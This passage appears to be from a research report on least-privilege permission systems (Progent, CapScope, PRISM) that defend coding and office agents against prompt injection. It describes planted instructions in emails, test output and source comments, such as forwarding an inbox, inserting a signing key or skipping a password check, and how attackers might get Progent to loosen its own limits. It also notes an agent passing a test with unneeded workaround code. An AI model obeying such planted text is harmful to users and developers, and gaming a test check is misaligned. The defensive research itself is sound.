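The policy model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before it has read anything from outside, so planted text can't influence that version. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for this. One of the recent emails contains a planted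 instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the policy model might propose permitting that too.

The legitimate request and the malicious one both arrive in emails, and Progent doesn't try to tell them apart. Instead, it uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules lies within another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

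A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change expands the agent's permissions, so it needs a person's approval or a preset rule that allows it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving bank accounts, Slack, travel bookings, and emails and files. Some tool outputs contain planted instructions, and the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. AgentDojo has no software repository tasks, so it can't show whether an agent could still fix a bug under a given policy. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent. GPT-4o wrote the policies for all the results below.

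| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

For these tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, which simulates a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Without any updates, the first policy cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, which was most of the benefit.

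No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would refuse to add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients. Developers approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a real reviewer might do worse. However, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions, and people may read occasional requests more carefully.

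An attacker who knows about Progent could write instructions for the policy model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own limits. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks with automatic approval on, and the attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues don't report how many necessary calls it blocked or how much time it added. Each tool call can require two extra requests to a model, one to decide whether the policy needs updating and another to write the update. These requests could noticeably slow a coding session with hundreds of tool calls.

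They also connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, and the attack success rate again fell to around 1%, but OpenHands was doing AgentDojo's tasks, not programming. The connection went through a proxy, which can't check tools built into the agent. A coding agent's file editor and shell are often built in, so to check them a developer would need Progent's other version, which requires changes to the agent's code.

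### CapScope

*Authority Is Not a String* tests its harness, CapScope, on software repair, so its results apply more directly to coding agents. Before the agent reads any file, a model is given the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which folders the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary code turns the prediction into fixed limits, and the harness checks every tool call against them. Text inside a file can't affect the prediction, but a malicious file name could, and the tests didn't include that attack.

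CapScope also divides the permissions between sub-agents. In one example, a sub-agent runs the tests, and the test output contains a fake notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put the new key in the source code. An attacker who knows that key could forge logins. The sub-agent may treat the notice as real, but it can't edit the code because it has permission only to run tests, and a different sub-agent does the editing.

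The experiment combined five Python repair tasks with instructions planted in five kinds of places: README files, `AGENTS.md`, skills, source code and command output. The researchers ran each combination three times under CapScope and three times under each of three less restrictive arrangements, for 75 runs per arrangement. The agent carried out the planted action in 3 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 with each of the others. It completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with each of the others.

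The drop in successful attacks is too large to be chance, but it comes from only five tasks. The effect on repairs is less clear, because a difference of up to four could easily be chance. The count of completed repairs also excludes cases where CapScope blocked a useful command and the agent found another way.

CapScope also needs a sandbox, because a permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, and search commands such as `grep` can read files outside the permitted folders.

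### PRISM and elastic least privilege

Progent and CapScope rely on a model's prediction of what a task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure it by taking tools away. They run a task in a resettable environment with and without a given tool, and define the tool's necessity as

Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it)

There are too many combinations of tools to test them all, so Luo and colleagues train a model on 512 runs per benchmark to predict the results of the rest. They then group tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. PRISM chooses a role for a new session from the text of the request alone, before any tool runs, so text planted in a tool's output cannot change that choice.

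The tests covered 325 tasks from AgentDojo and two other general benchmarks, with results averaged over four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM couldn't choose confidently between two roles and prompted the user to confirm the extra tools.

Luo and colleagues also calculated which high-risk tools an attacker could reach after taking over one tool, including cases where one tool's output supplies a value or credential that another needs. This is close to this report's definition of reachable authority. PRISM reduced the reachable share of high-risk tools from 100% to 15.9%, though this figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

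Coding may suit PRISM's method better than office work, because a project's tests quickly show whether the agent succeeded. The 512 runs took about 3.6 hours of computing in total, and a team would presumably have to repeat some of them as its projects and tools changed.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and request more as it works, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission expires and uses up part of a budget. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

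The price also rises as a session acquires more of a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted content and outward communication. It is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third. An element counts for the rest of the session, even after its permission expires, because the data is still in the prompt. In the earlier staging example, this rule would have stopped a session that had read a public issue and the order records from opening a public pull request.

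The service that issues credentials enforces all this outside the model, so planted text could lead the agent to waste its budget but couldn't raise the limits. The agent can see how much of its budget each option would use, so it could choose a route that uses less for the same result. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents would do so, and they note that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget.

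### A blocked download and a permitted push

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing date test. A system like CapScope predicts that the agent will need to edit the source folder and run `npm test`. The test output then shows that the fault is in an outdated date library and that a newer release fixes it. The agent tries to install the release, but the system blocks the command because it isn't on its list of predicted actions. Blocking a call that the task needs is known as a false denial.

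The agent might give up, or it might write its own date-handling code. In the second case, the test would pass, and a benchmark that checked only the test would count that as a success, even though the company would have to maintain code it didn't need.

With Progent, the installation would require expanding the agent's permissions, so the request would go to the approver. CapScope can also ask the user for one more permission, though the researchers turned this off for their experiment. Approval can still be unsafe, because a planted message in the test output could recommend a malicious package in much the same words. The developer can reduce the risk by approving one version of one package with its installation scripts turned off, but that wouldn't help if the malicious code ran later, during the tests.

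False denials can add up even when the predictions are good. If a task needs 20 separate permissions and the system predicts each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it grants all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Suppose the developer also asks the agent to push the fix to a branch called `fix-dates`, and the policy allows pushes only there. A comment in a source file contains an instruction to make the code skip the password check for one account. The agent makes that change and pushes it with the fix. The command, repository and branch all match the policy, so the push goes through.

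Progent's email example has the same gap, because its rule fixes who receives the Slack message but allows any text. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent misuse of a legitimately authorised tool. CapScope's division of work among sub-agents helps if the instruction appears in test output, but not here, because the sub-agent that edits the source file has to read the comment.

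A stricter policy might allow edits only to the file that handles dates. It would block this backdoor if the password check is in another file, but it would also cause a false denial whenever the real fault is outside the date file.

### Fixed rules, model-written rules and training

The best evidence for fixed rules comes from ASB, where attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time with GPT-4o's policies and never with human-written rules. Most of GPT-4o's failures involved attack tools that looked relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues think even a person couldn't have spotted these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

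Iyer and Babu also relied on human judgement, labelling each tool's risk by hand. They hid high-risk tools until the session contained trusted evidence of authorisation, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. On their own benchmark, this stopped every planted instruction aimed at a hidden tool, and tests with seven commercial and open models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when they let the planted text forge the authorisation.

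Writing rules by hand is practical for ten known kinds of agent, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls it error-prone, and few developers would do it for every bug. CapScope offers some evidence for having a model write the rules instead, since it cut successful attacks to 3 in 75 without anyone writing a policy for each task. The model will sometimes be wrong about which permissions a task needs, but under CapScope it predicts them before reading any hostile file.

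Training is meant to make the agent itself prefer low privilege. Yang and colleagues showed small models examples of the desired behaviour, rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools, and penalised them for escalating too early. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 still chose an over-privileged tool in 39.7% of scenarios, and a version designed for longer reasoning did so in 18.9%.

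This training may help an agent choose better among the tools a policy permits, which a policy can't do. But 18.9% is too high for a security boundary, and none of Yang and colleagues' scenarios included an attacker. Training models to resist prompt injection seems to work better. Without Progent, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 4.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained for this purpose.

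Progent reduced that 4.8% further, to 0.3%, so combining the approaches works better than using either alone. A company could write a few fixed prohibitions, such as no access to production, and let a model set narrower permissions for each task. Progent supports this and prevents the model's rules from overriding the fixed ones. A well-trained agent would then misuse the remaining permissions less often. How much each part would contribute in coding is still unknown.

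### What a decisive coding test would measure

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) has a useful design for such a test. For each task, the researchers list the permitted actions and resources by hand, then compare a broad token with one restricted to that list and with two versions that add further checks. When the service refuses a request, the agent gets a separate chance to recover. The design isolates the effect of narrow permissions, but it doesn't test whether a system could have derived them from the developer's request.

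A test of coding agents would have to cover both. Researchers could give the same agent the same repositories, tasks and planted instructions, and compare the developer's usual credentials with three alternatives: rules written by hand, rules that a model fixes at the start, and rules that a model can later expand with approval. They would repeat each condition with a model trained to prefer low privilege. They would also have to control every credential the agent could reach.

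The test should include some tasks with needs that appear only during the work, such as the new date library. It should also include some attacks that require permissions beyond the task and others, such as the backdoor, that require only the permissions the task needs. Researchers should report the results for these two groups of attacks separately, since an average would depend mostly on how many of each they had included.

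Besides attempted and successful attacks, the researchers would record:

- completed tasks, with a review of the code as well as the test results;
- false denials, as a share of the calls that the task needed;
- approval requests per session, and how real developers answered them;
- the time that the checks added.

Luo and colleagues' method of removing tools would show which calls a task needed. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that tests should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agent did. An agent may finish a task without causing harm while its token still allows it to delete 40 repositories.

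The test would also need to be much larger than CapScope's. Researchers would need about 340 independent runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in completed repairs from 96% to 91%, the largest gap in that experiment. Repeating the same five tasks wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.
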